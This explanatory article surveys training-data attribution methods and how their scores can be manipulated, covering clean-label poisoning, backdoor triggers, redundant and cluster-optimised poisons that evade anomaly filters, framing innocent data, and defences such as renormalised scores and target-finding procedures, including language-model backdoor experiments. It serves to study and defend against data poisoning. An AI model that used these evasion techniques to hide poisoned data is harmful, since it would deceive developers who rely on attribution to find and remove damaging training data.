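# How attribution scores can be manipulated to hide poisoned data or implicate benign data

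## How attribution scores are computed, used and attacked

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model, and assign each example a number called its attribution score. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s worked out how much a fitted model would change if they dropped one observation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern neural networks. Developers can use the scores to find training data that has damaged a model, and several researchers have proposed using them to pay people for data that improved one. Both uses give people a reason to falsify the scores, since a saboteur would want to hide damaging data and a seller would want ordinary data to look valuable.

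### A photograph of a fish

Koh and Liang built an image classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and fish. They took Inception, a network already trained on a large image collection, and retrained only its last layer, using 900 photographs of each animal. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked the same setup in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish, the target, as a dog. The attacker cannot edit the target but can get one picture into the training set, for instance by posting it where a web scraper will collect it.

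The attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, the base image, and makes imperceptible changes to its pixels until the network's internal features for it nearly match those for the target, a photograph of a fish. The altered picture still looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog". Training then rotates the classifier's decision boundary, by 23 degrees on average in these experiments, until the altered picture falls on the dog side. Because the fish photograph has almost the same features, the classifier now labels it a dog too. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this for 1,099 different targets, and adding one altered picture caused the target to be misclassified every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%, too little for anyone monitoring accuracy to notice.

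The doctored dog picture is a poison, a training example that someone has inserted or altered to make the model misbehave. Because its label is correct, the attack counts as clean-label poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as poisoning in which the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. An attacker who also controls labels has an easier job, because they can insert examples with the wrong label. A backdoor is a planted misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the dog-and-fish case, the attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some training fish and label them "dog", so that the model classifies any fish photograph with the square as a dog.

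This example favors the attacker because the retrained layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could fit almost any unusual picture. When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a different network, they needed 50 poisons per target and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

### Four ways to score a training example

The direct way to find the one bad picture among the poisoned classifier's 1,801 is to remove each picture in turn, retrain, and see how the classifier's output on the target changes. That change is called the leave-one-out effect. Retraining once per training example is typically infeasible for large models, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out, so people use approximations and substitutes.

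The cheapest is the gradient dot product. A model's loss on an example measures how badly it fits the example's label. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. One training step on an example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights $w$ by $-\eta\nabla\ell(w,z)$. To a first approximation, that move lowers the loss on some other input $z'$ by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. The method TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up this quantity over saved copies of the model from different points in training:

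$$\text{score}(z,z')=\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla\ell(w_k,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_k,z')$$

In a toy version, the classifier has two weights, both zero, and each photograph is described by two features. The target fish has features (1, 2). We want to explain why the model labels it a dog, so we use the loss for the label "dog". With the usual logistic loss, a photograph's gradient at these weights is minus half its features if the label is "dog" and plus half if the label is "fish". The target's gradient is therefore (−0.5, −1).

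| Training picture | Features | Gradient | Dot product with target | Score at learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, labelled dog | (0.8, 2) | (−0.4, −1) | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary dog | (2, −1) | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fish | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.10 |

The poison has the highest score, and the ordinary fish, which pulls the target back towards its true class, has a negative score. If the model takes the training step on the poison, the loss for "dog" on the target falls from 0.693 to 0.580, a drop of 0.113 compared with the predicted 0.12. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss at each step. The score depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, so *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proposes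 a "renormalised" version that divides the lengths out.

A plain dot product takes no account of how firmly the other training examples hold each weight in place. The influence function does, by inserting the inverse of the Hessian $H$ between the two gradients. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves around the trained weights $\hat w$. With $n$ training examples,

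$$\text{score}(z,z')=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w,z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat w,z)$$

This estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if the developer removed $z$ and retrained. Curvature can change how the examples rank. If the loss in the toy case has curvature 2 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, then before division by $n$, the poison's score rises from 1.2 to 2.1 and the ordinary dog's falls from 0 to −0.75.

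The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model trained to its minimum, and neither holds for deep networks. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small convolutional network that had not finished converging. But Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to understate the effect of a removal when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples.

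The memorization score needs no separate test input. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much likelier a model is to label an example correctly when that example is in the training set:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the dataset, and $h$ is the resulting classifier. The probabilities arise because training starts from random weights. If models trained with a strange dog photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it only 20% of the time, the photograph's score is 0.75. This is a form of self-influence, because the training example is also the test input. Computing the score directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset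 on random 70% subsets and, for each example, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it.

Marginal contribution starts from the performance of the whole model. Let $V(S)$ be the test accuracy, or another measure of quality, of a model trained on the data $S$. The leave-one-out value of contributor $i$ to a full dataset $D$ is $V(D)-V(D\setminus\{i\})$. The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, adapted from game theory, averages the contributor's effect over all the orders in which the $n$ contributors could join:

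$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Leave-one-out and Shapley values differ when sellers hold duplicate data. Suppose two sellers hold identical photographs, and a classifier reaches 50% accuracy with neither set, 90% with one, and 90% with both. Removing either set leaves accuracy unchanged, so both sellers have a leave-one-out value of zero. The Shapley value averages over both joining orders. The first seller to join adds 40 points and the second adds none, so each averages 20. That seems fairer to two honest sellers, but a seller can also gain credit by copying someone else's data.

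Ghorbani and Zou argue for the Shapley value because, up to a constant factor, it is the only score that meets three conditions. Data that never changes performance must have no value, interchangeable data must have equal value, and values must add up when performance measures do. Computing the Shapley value exactly requires considering every subset of contributors, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of contributors. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate it by adding contributors' data in random orders, stopping each time once further additions barely change performance.

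### The sign of a score

As written above, all four scores follow the same convention, in which a high positive score means the example pushed the model towards the behaviour in question. That behaviour is labelling the fish "dog" for the target fish, labelling the example itself correctly for a memorization score, and performing well overall for a marginal contribution.

Papers use different sign conventions for attribution scores, and the differences can reverse a ranking. Garima and colleagues give positive scores to examples that reduce the loss, as does the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) when it describes their method. Koh and Liang measure how the loss changes when an example gains weight, so their formula begins with a minus sign and helpful examples have negative influence, though they often report the negated value. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling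 Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so helpful examples have positive influence. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) keeps the minus sign but treats the examples with the highest scores as the most valuable, although the formula as printed gives those scores to examples that raise the test loss.

A less obvious mistake is to compute the scores against the target's true label. In the toy example, the poison lowers the target's loss for the predicted label, "dog", and raises it for the true label, "fish". Scoring against "fish" therefore reverses the signs of all three scores and ranks the poison last. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid this by always scoring against the predicted label.

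Language models offer a wider choice of what to measure attribution against, since a response contains many words and only some of them may reflect the attack. In one backdoor experiment, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that gradient similarity ranked the planted examples no better than chance when measured against the loss on the whole response (0.095 on a precision-recall measure, compared with 0.105 for random ordering). The same method scored 0.296 when measured against the margin between possible answers. A defender's choice of measure can therefore hide poisoned data even if the attacker does nothing to manipulate the scores.

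### Blame and payment

The first use of the scores is to clean the training data. A developer who notices a bad prediction ranks the training examples by their scores for that prediction, removes the highest-scoring ones, and retrains. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that this should work because an attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to have a large effect on the target, and in the fish case a single picture has to produce the entire effect.

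Self-influence allows a similar search when no particular prediction looks wrong, because a model often learns a wrong label mainly from the mislabelled example itself. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a standard image dataset, ranked the examples by self-influence, and found more than 80% of the errors in the top fifth. They gave each altered image the wrong label that a model trained on the correct data had scored highest. They did not test errors designed to rank lower, which an attacker would use.

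The second use is paying people for their data. Ghorbani and Zou had in mind patients whose medical records might train a diagnostic model. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a consortium that reimburses hospitals according to how much each one's data helps with rare conditions. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule under which the $k$ highest-scoring training examples for each prediction in a validation set each earn a fixed sum, and the rest earn nothing. With 100 validation photographs and $k=10$, there are 1,000 paid places, and a seller whose pictures occupy 50 of them receives 5% of the money. The rule ignores small scores because they are the least reliable, but it also means that raising an example's score just past the cut-off earns as much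 as raising it far past.

A high score suggests that a training example was harmful if the prediction was wrong and useful if it was right, but the score alone doesn't show which. The memorization score has this problem. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) explains that the score appeals to data markets because it needs no agreed test set and because rare examples that a model has to memorize can matter a great deal for accuracy. But when Feldman and Zhang looked at their high-scoring images, they found unusual but genuine examples mixed with outliers and labelling errors. A market that paid by this score would therefore pay for some of the errors too. Mislabelled examples tend to come last in Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley ranking, which is based on overall accuracy, so the same mislabelled image can rank at the top by one method and at the bottom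 by the other, even when both are working as intended.

### Who attacks, and what they want

A data contributor, a model trainer or a federated client could manipulate attribution scores. The contributor supplies examples, and the trainer uses them to train a model. In federated learning, clients keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. Each party might want to lower the score of harmful data, or raise the score of its own data or someone else's.

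| | Data contributor | Model trainer | Federated client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | Its own examples, sometimes only slightly and without touching labels | The model's weights, through training or later fine-tuning | Its local data and the update it sends |
| May know | Anything from the answers of an earlier model to the full clean dataset and training settings | The data and the model, sometimes also the test set; perhaps not the scoring method | The shared model in each round and the general type of scoring rule |
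| Cannot change | Other people's data, the training, the scoring | The data and the score calculation, if others control them | Other clients' data, the server's combining and scoring |
| Gain from lowering the score of harmful data | Its poisons survive a clean-up | The source of a fault stays hidden | Its harmful contribution escapes blame |
| Gain from raising the score of its own data | A larger payment | Data it already owns displaces data it must pay for | A larger share of the reward |
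| Gain from raising the score of someone else's data | The developer discards innocent data | A seller in league with the trainer earns more | Another client takes the blame |

Raising someone else's score benefits them when scores determine pay, but when the developer uses scores to decide what to delete, it is a form of framing, because innocent data or an innocent contributor gets blamed for a misbehaviour.

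Studies differ considerably in what they assume the contributor knows, and their results depend on it. Hammoudeh and Lowd assume a strong opponent who may have the clean training data, the training settings and any pre-trained starting weights, and lacks only the random seed. They also test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the detection method and optimises the poisons to evade it. Wang and colleagues assume a contributor who knows much less, never learning the exact training or validation data, the model's weights or the scores, and who may make only small changes to real examples. This contributor can learn from an earlier round of the same market, either by training imitation models on similar data (the Shadow Attack) or by querying the earlier model and crafting outliers (the Outlier Attack). In Do and colleagues' study, the seller changes only the data it sells and does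 not know which version of the memorization score the market uses.

In Gao and colleagues' attack, a federated client receives the shared model every round and can estimate the direction in which the honest clients are collectively moving from the difference between two successive versions. It then adds synthetic training examples that push its own update the same way. This raises the client's score and shrinks most of the other clients' shares. Gao and colleagues formally require that the attack not visibly change the shared model's accuracy.

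Model trainers are the hardest to guard against, because they can manipulate the model without changing the data or the score calculation. Yadav and colleagues study a trainer who searches for weights that give nearly the same test accuracy as the unmanipulated model but put a chosen example at the top of the influence ranking.

Some attackers want to lower the scores of good data, an aim outside the three in the table. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) includes attacks in which one client lowers a chosen rival's contribution score. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI company that owes authors money whenever their books score among the top examples for a generated text. The company fine-tunes its model on the authors' books and makes it partly unlearn free ones, which shifts the high scores onto the free books. On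 a small language model, this cut the authors' share of the payments by 62.5% under one common attribution method and by 16.7% under another. It also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next word-piece in the authors' own text from 68% to 48%. The company needed no access to the scoring method and used only operations that developers already perform for other reasons, so intent would be very hard to prove.

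## Why a harmful example can score low without any effort to hide

A poisoned example can rank low in attribution scores even when the defender measures attribution for the right prediction and the attacker hasn't disguised the example. Most methods approximate the effect of retraining instead of actually retraining, and the approximation can be poor for the unusual examples that attackers insert. Exact retraining can also mislead, because many attacks use more poisoned examples than they need, so removing one may change little. An attacker who knows about these errors can exploit them before optimising anything.

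### Leverage

The influence function assumes that removing an example leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged. But each training example adds curvature along the direction of its own features, which limits how far the weights move in that direction. If few other examples add curvature there, removing the example lets the weights move further than the formula predicts, so its score is too small.

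For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, the size of the error follows in a few lines. Let $x$ be the example's features, $y$ its label (0 or 1) and $\hat y$ the probability that the model gives to label 1. The example's gradient is $(\hat y-y)x$, and it adds $\beta xx^\top$ to the Hessian, where $\beta=\hat y(1-\hat y)$. Let $H$ now stand for the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average, so that the factor $1/n$ drops out. The influence function then predicts that removing the example shifts the weights by

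$$\Delta_{\text{IF}}=H^{-1}(\hat y-y)x.$$

A better estimate comes from one step of Newton's method on the loss of the remaining examples. The method replaces the loss with the quadratic surface that has the same slope and curvature at the current weights, and jumps to that surface's lowest point. At the trained weights all the gradients add up to zero, so the remaining examples' gradient is $-(\hat y-y)x$. Their Hessian is $H-\beta xx^\top$, and the step is

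$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=(H-\beta xx^\top)^{-1}(\hat y-y)x.$$

Only the matrix has changed. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after a subtraction of this kind, turns the new expression into the old one with a correction:

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{IF}}}{1-h},\qquad h=\beta\,x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

Statisticians call $h$ the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the example supplies most of the curvature along its own direction. The ordinary score equals the Newton estimate multiplied by $1-h$, so it is 90% of that estimate at a leverage of 0.1 but only 10% at 0.9.

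Rubinstein and Hopkins call the corrected estimate the rescaled influence function. To predict the effect of removing a group, they add up the corrected estimates for its members. Once a developer has inverted the Hessian, the correction takes only one more multiplication per example.

If every score were too small by the same factor, a defender who only ranks examples would be unaffected. The ranking fails when leverage varies between examples. Suppose a poison has a score of 0.03 and a leverage of 0.9, while an ordinary example has a score of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.1. The ordinary example ranks first, but after correcting for leverage, the poison scores 0.3 and the ordinary example scores 0.11.

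Large models make this more likely. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the leverages of the training examples add up to the number of weights. A model with 100 weights and 10,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.01, so the correction hardly matters. With 5,000 weights the average is 0.5, and a typical score is half of what it should be. Rubinstein and Hopkins saw this pattern when they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from five image, text and audio datasets and retrained. The rescaled estimates closely followed the actual changes, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The two kinds of estimate agreed when examples far outnumbered weights or when regularisation was strong. On a dataset of cats and dogs, the ordinary influence function ranked the removed groups in the wrong order.

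Rubinstein and Hopkins also tried a simple poisoning attack on a classifier that separates trucks from automobiles, with 2,048 features and 9,600 training images. The attacker adds a mislabelled copy of a random test image to the training set. Rubinstein and Hopkins used each method to predict how removing the copy would change the classifier's output on that image, then compared the predictions with the result of retraining without the copy. The rescaled estimates came close, and the ordinary ones were too small.

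Rubinstein and Hopkins present this as an attack that would fool detectors based on influence functions. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because it compares effect sizes and does not count how many poisons a detector would miss. A poison whose score is half what it should be may still rank first. They also do not expect the rescaled version to be a secure general defence.

The evidence that leverage can change which example ranks first is firmer. In linear regression the Newton step is exact because the loss is quadratic, so dividing by $1-h$ gives the true leave-one-out effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that the ordinary influence function can fail to identify the single most influential example. In one of the paper's small datasets, the influence function ranks point 8 first, but removing point 1, which has the highest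 leverage, changes the prediction more. This matters because researchers had generally treated the influence function as reliable in linear models and blamed its errors on the complexity of neural networks.

For logistic regression, the Newton step is itself an approximation, though a good one. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses a model with $d$ weights, randomly drawn features and far more than $d^2$ examples. When one example is removed, the influence function's error is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or roughly 30 for 1,000 weights, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

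### The low-loss penalty

A poison can also score low because the model has learned it well. The gradient $(\hat y-y)x$ shrinks as the prediction approaches the label, and so does every score that multiplies by it. If an untrained model gives the poison's label a probability of 0.5, the gradient is half the size of the poison's feature vector $x$. Once training raises that probability to 0.99, the gradient is only 1% of the size of $x$.

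Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that when a model has a single output and uses a standard loss such as logistic loss, the example with the lower loss always has the smaller gradient with respect to that output. There are exceptions when a model has several outputs.

The toy classifier from the previous section shows how this can reverse a ranking. The target fish has features (1, 2) and the poison has (0.8, 2). We add an ordinary dog with features (1, 0.2) and suppose that training moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.42, 2.13). The last column gives the cosine of the angle between each picture's gradient and the target's, which compares only their directions.

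| Training picture | Probability of "dog" after training | Dot product with target before training | Dot product with target after training | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary dog | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.0039 | 0.61 |

Before training, the poison scores much higher than the ordinary dog picture. After training, the dog picture scores almost nine times as high as the poison, even though the poison's features match the target's much more closely. A defender who looks only at the finished model would therefore suspect the wrong picture. Adding the scores from before and after training, as TracIn does, gives the poison the higher total, but only because one of the copies was saved before the model had learned the poison.

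Hammoudeh and Lowd designed an experiment in which attribution should have been very easy. They took 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained only on the photographs classified handwritten digits almost at random, while networks also trained on the zeros classified every test zero as an airplane. The added zeros were therefore clearly responsible for those predictions.

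They then trained 30 networks and applied four existing attribution methods to a test zero. None consistently ranked training zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The networks fit the zeros so easily that their typical loss on them was several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. Methods that used only the finished model did worst, by up to a factor of ten.

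Their remedy is the renormalisation mentioned in the previous section, which divides out the gradients' lengths. The version that worked best, called GAS for gradient aggregated similarity, applies it to TracIn. At each saved copy of the model, the developer divides the target's gradient and every training example's gradient by their own lengths. Only the directions remain, so the dot product becomes the cosine in the table above. The score is the sum of these cosines over the saved copies, weighted by the learning rate:

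$$\text{GAS}(z,z')=\sum_k \eta_k\,\frac{\nabla\ell(w_k,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_k,z')}{\lVert\nabla\ell(w_k,z)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(w_k,z')\rVert}$$

Within one saved copy of the model, dividing by the length of the target's gradient does not change the ranking, because every training example's score is divided by the same number. The division matters when scores are added across copies, because the target's gradient tends to be longest early in training or when the model is still predicting a different label. Without it, copies saved at those times would dominate the sum.

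A variant divides each layer's gradient by its own length. In one pair of backdoor experiments, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the target's gradient length, so a single division for the whole network could hide evidence in the layers between them.

In the experiment with the zeros, all the renormalised methods consistently put zeros in the top five places. The biggest improvement was 25-fold on a precision-recall measure, which reaches 1 when every poison ranks above every clean example. On four published attacks, renormalising the methods that use only the finished model improved them by as much as 600 times. Since the measure cannot exceed 1, a gain that large means the original method had scored below 0.002, so these ratios reflect how poor the old scores were as much as how good the new ones are.

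Hammoudeh and Lowd's clean-up results are easier to interpret. They started from a known target, removed the training examples with unusually high GAS scores, and retrained, repeating this until the model classified the target correctly.

| Attack | Success rate before clean-up | Poisons removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in image classification | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
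| Poisoned text | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label poisoned images | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure continues until the attack on the chosen target fails, so that failure was guaranteed. The achievement is that little clean data was lost. The procedure also partly protected inputs that nobody had examined. After a clean-up based on one target, the speech backdoor's success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

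The clean-up stops once enough poisons have been removed, so the lower figure for clean-label images does not mean that GAS missed a third of the poisons. Still, the clean-label attack was the hardest of the four for GAS. On a slightly reduced version of the attack with 40 poisons, GAS scored 0.73 on the precision-recall measure, so some poisons ranked below clean images.

GAS gives the same score to two training examples whose gradients point in the same direction, even if one gradient is longer and so moves the weights further. It therefore ranks examples by how closely their training signal resembles the target's, and no longer estimates what would happen if the developer removed them. This makes GAS less suitable for pricing data, but useful when an attack involves many similar poisons.

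### Redundant poisons

Leverage makes an estimate differ from the true leave-one-out effect. A defender with enough compute to retrain without each example in turn would not need to correct for leverage. Such retraining does not help when several poisons have the same effect, because the others keep the attack going after the defender removes one. Each poison's leave-one-out effect is then small, so a low score is accurate.

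In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this problem in a small image classifier. Their training set held just under 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, including 20 poisons that carried a red square as the trigger. When they ranked the training images by influence function, only 2 of the 20 poisons were among the 190 highest-scoring images.

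Lin and colleagues retrained the model 39 times, leaving out one image each time, to find out whether better estimates of the leave-one-out effect would help find the poisons. They chose the ten images with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, and every poison not already among those. Many of the poisons had leave-one-out effects almost as small as those of clean images. They concluded that even a more precise estimate of the effect would not be enough to find the poisons.

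In a related experiment with 50 poisons, randomly removing up to half of the training data did not weaken the attack. Removing half would have left about 25 poisons, which was evidently enough.

Part of what Lin and colleagues saw may be noise, because they trained only one model for each image they left out, and two training runs on identical data can differ by more than a single image's effect. The *f-INE* method (2025) defines influence through a statistical test that accounts for this randomness. In one experiment, poisoned instructions made a language model more negative about Joe Biden. f-INE ranked more than 60% of the poisons in the top fifth of the data, compared with 44% for LESS, an existing attribution method, and 20% expected from a random ordering. Accounting for randomness helps, but a developer who inspected only that top fifth would still miss more than a third of the poisons,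 even though they were not built to evade the method.

The effect of redundancy can be calculated exactly for identical poisons in linear regression. Let each copy have influence score $s$ and leverage $h$. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for removing any group of examples, and for $j$ identical copies it reduces to

$$\text{change}=\frac{j\,s}{1-jh}.$$

Take ten copies, each with a leverage of 0.09 and a score of 1.

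| Copies removed | Sum of their influence scores | Actual change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 47 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

Removing all ten has about 91 times the effect of removing one, and more than half of the change comes from removing the last copy. A benign example with a leave-one-out effect of 2 would outrank each of the ten poisons, even though together they cause a change of 100. Hu and colleagues show that the ratio between the group's effect and a single copy's effect grows without limit as the leverage approaches one divided by the number of copies.

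The leverage correction, which multiplies a lone poison's score by ten, barely changes the scores of ten copies. The copies share the curvature along their common direction, so each can have a leverage of at most 0.1, and dividing by $1-h$ raises its score by at most 11%. The accuracy guarantee for the rescaled influence function doesn't cover this case either, because Rubinstein and Hopkins assume that different examples point in largely unrelated directions, and an attacker who inserts near-copies breaks that assumption.

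Redundancy also increases the low-loss penalty, because a network fits an example more closely when the training set contains many similar ones. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's frog-and-airplane experiment, removing one zero would very likely have changed little, because 149 others would have remained, though they did not test this by retraining. GAS succeeded there because it measures how similar gradients are in direction. Identical poisons have gradients that point the same way, so adding copies does not dilute their scores. However, an attacker who knows the method can try to make the poisons' gradients point in a different direction.

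A defender might instead look for groups of examples that matter together. Adding up individual scores can badly understate a group's effect, as the table shows, and can also overstate it. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates may each look highly influential even though adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Its method adds a term for each pair of examples in the group, and it ranked groups much more accurately than earlier influence-based methods on six combinations of dataset and model. A defender using it for detection still has to choose which groups to test, because there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

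Examples can hide each other's influence even when they are not copies. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes "masked" influence, where an example looks unimportant until the defender has removed certain others. Statisticians have known about this since at least 1980, as *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) recounts, and the usual response has been to remove the highest-scoring example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again and repeat.

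Hu and colleagues found that this stepwise procedure beat a single ranking on a regression task, a classification task and a small neural network. They also proved that it finds the right pair in some cases where a single ranking chooses two examples whose effects partly cancel. The stepwise procedure can still fail on clusters of copies, because the scores of the remaining copies rise only after the defender removes one. If some other example has a larger individual effect, the procedure removes that example first and never reverses the choice. Hammoudeh and Lowd's clean-up also rescores after each round, but it can remove many examples at once and starts from scores that copying does not dilute.

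The Shapley value handles redundancy better than leave-one-out does. The two sellers with identical photographs had leave-one-out values of zero, but their Shapley values were positive. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) finds the same pattern in larger clusters of similar examples, whose members share the cluster's value equally if one of them is enough for the model to handle such cases correctly. By the same reasoning, if any one of 20 identical poisons is enough for an attack to succeed, each has a Shapley value of 0.05. With 100 poisons, each would have a value of 0.01, so an attacker can still lower each poison's score by adding more.

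Lin and colleagues use a close relative of the Shapley value, which they call the average marginal effect. They draw many random subsets containing 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training data and train a model on each. For every model, they record how strongly it predicts the attacker's label on the target. They then fit a regression that predicts those results from which examples were present and sets most examples' coefficients to zero. A small subset may contain only a few poisons, so adding one more can noticeably change the result.

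With 20 poisons, the method found 59% of them on average, and 95% of the images it flagged were poisons. This required training about 2,500 models. Fine-tuning an existing model on about 15,000 subsets instead raised the share of poisons found to 65%. The method did better on the clean-label attack with doctored images like those of Shafahi and colleagues, finding all ten poisons among 4,960 images with about 1,000 models. Lin and colleagues set the number of models using the true number of poisons, which a defender facing a real attack would not know.

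## Poisons optimised to score low

Attackers can also search for poisons that score low, meaning that they still change the model but the defender's detection method ranks them among the ordinary data. This approach worked well against filters that look for unusual examples. There is less evidence on whether it works against attribution scores, and most of it comes from Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests of their own detector.

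### Getting past anomaly filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studies an attacker who adds a few poisons to the training data to raise a classifier's overall error rate. The defender discards the most anomalous 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The paper considers five filters. One discards examples far from the centre of their class, and another measures that distance only along the line joining the two class centres. The other three discard examples with a high loss, examples that fit poorly into the main directions of variation in the data, and examples far from their nearest neighbours.

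Let $D_c$ be the clean data, $D_p$ the poisons, and $\mathcal F$ the region of examples that pass the filters. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\ L(\hat w;D_{\text{test}}),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w L(w;D_c\cup D_p).$$

The attacker considers only poisons that the filters would let through, and wants the ones that most damage test performance once the defender has trained on them.

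One of the three attacks that Koh and colleagues developed solves this by gradient ascent, with the gradient taken from the influence function. Instead of estimating the effect of removing an example, the attacker estimates how the average test loss would change if the features $\tilde x$ of a poison with label $\tilde y$ moved slightly:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x}=-\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat w;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial w\,\partial \tilde x}$$

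Here $g_{\text{test}}$ is the average gradient over the test set. The attacker moves the poison a small step in this direction. If the step takes the poison outside $\mathcal F$, the attacker moves it to the nearest point inside. The attacker then retrains the model and repeats.

This works for the two filters based on class centres, because a few poisons hardly move a centre and the permitted region stays almost fixed. To get past the other three filters, the attacker puts the poisons close together. This gives each poison near neighbours, and it lowers the poisons' loss because the model tends to fit a cluster more closely than a lone point. Clustering need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression or a two-class support vector machine (another kind of linear classifier) with a fixed, convex permitted region for each class, copies of just two poisons,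 one per class, can produce any weights that a more varied set could.

On Enron emails, poisons amounting to 3% of the clean data raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% despite the filters. On film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. A simpler gradient attack, without clustering and some other refinements, never raised the Enron error above 10%. Results also depended on the data, since the full gradient attack had no appreciable effect on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s.

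These filters measure how unusual an example looks and do not estimate how much it changes the model. The Enron result therefore does not show that the same poisons would escape attribution, especially since the attack maximises their combined effect on the test loss. However, two design features should lower individual scores. Near-copies share their effect, so removing one changes little. In another attack, the attacker chooses in advance which weights the defender should end up with, and can require every poison to have a low loss under those weights. This shrinks the poisons' gradients, and therefore any score that multiplies by the gradient.

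### How FIT finds a target

The clean-up described in the previous section starts from a known target, but a developer may not know which prediction an attacker has changed. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore built a larger procedure, FIT (framework for identifying targets), that also looks for the target. Both rely on the assumption that a few poisons must each have a large effect on the target.

The developer picks the test inputs worth checking. For each one, the developer computes the GAS score of every training example against the model's predicted label. This list of scores is the input's influence vector, $v$. The developer then converts each score into an anomaly score,

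$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\mu}{Q},$$

where $\mu$ is the median of the vector and $Q$ measures its spread. To get $Q$, the developer takes the differences between all pairs of scores, sorts them, picks the value about a quarter of the way up, and multiplies it by a constant so that it matches the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution. The usual mean and standard deviation would be a poor choice because the poisons' own extreme scores would inflate them. The median and $Q$ can tolerate outliers in up to half of the data.

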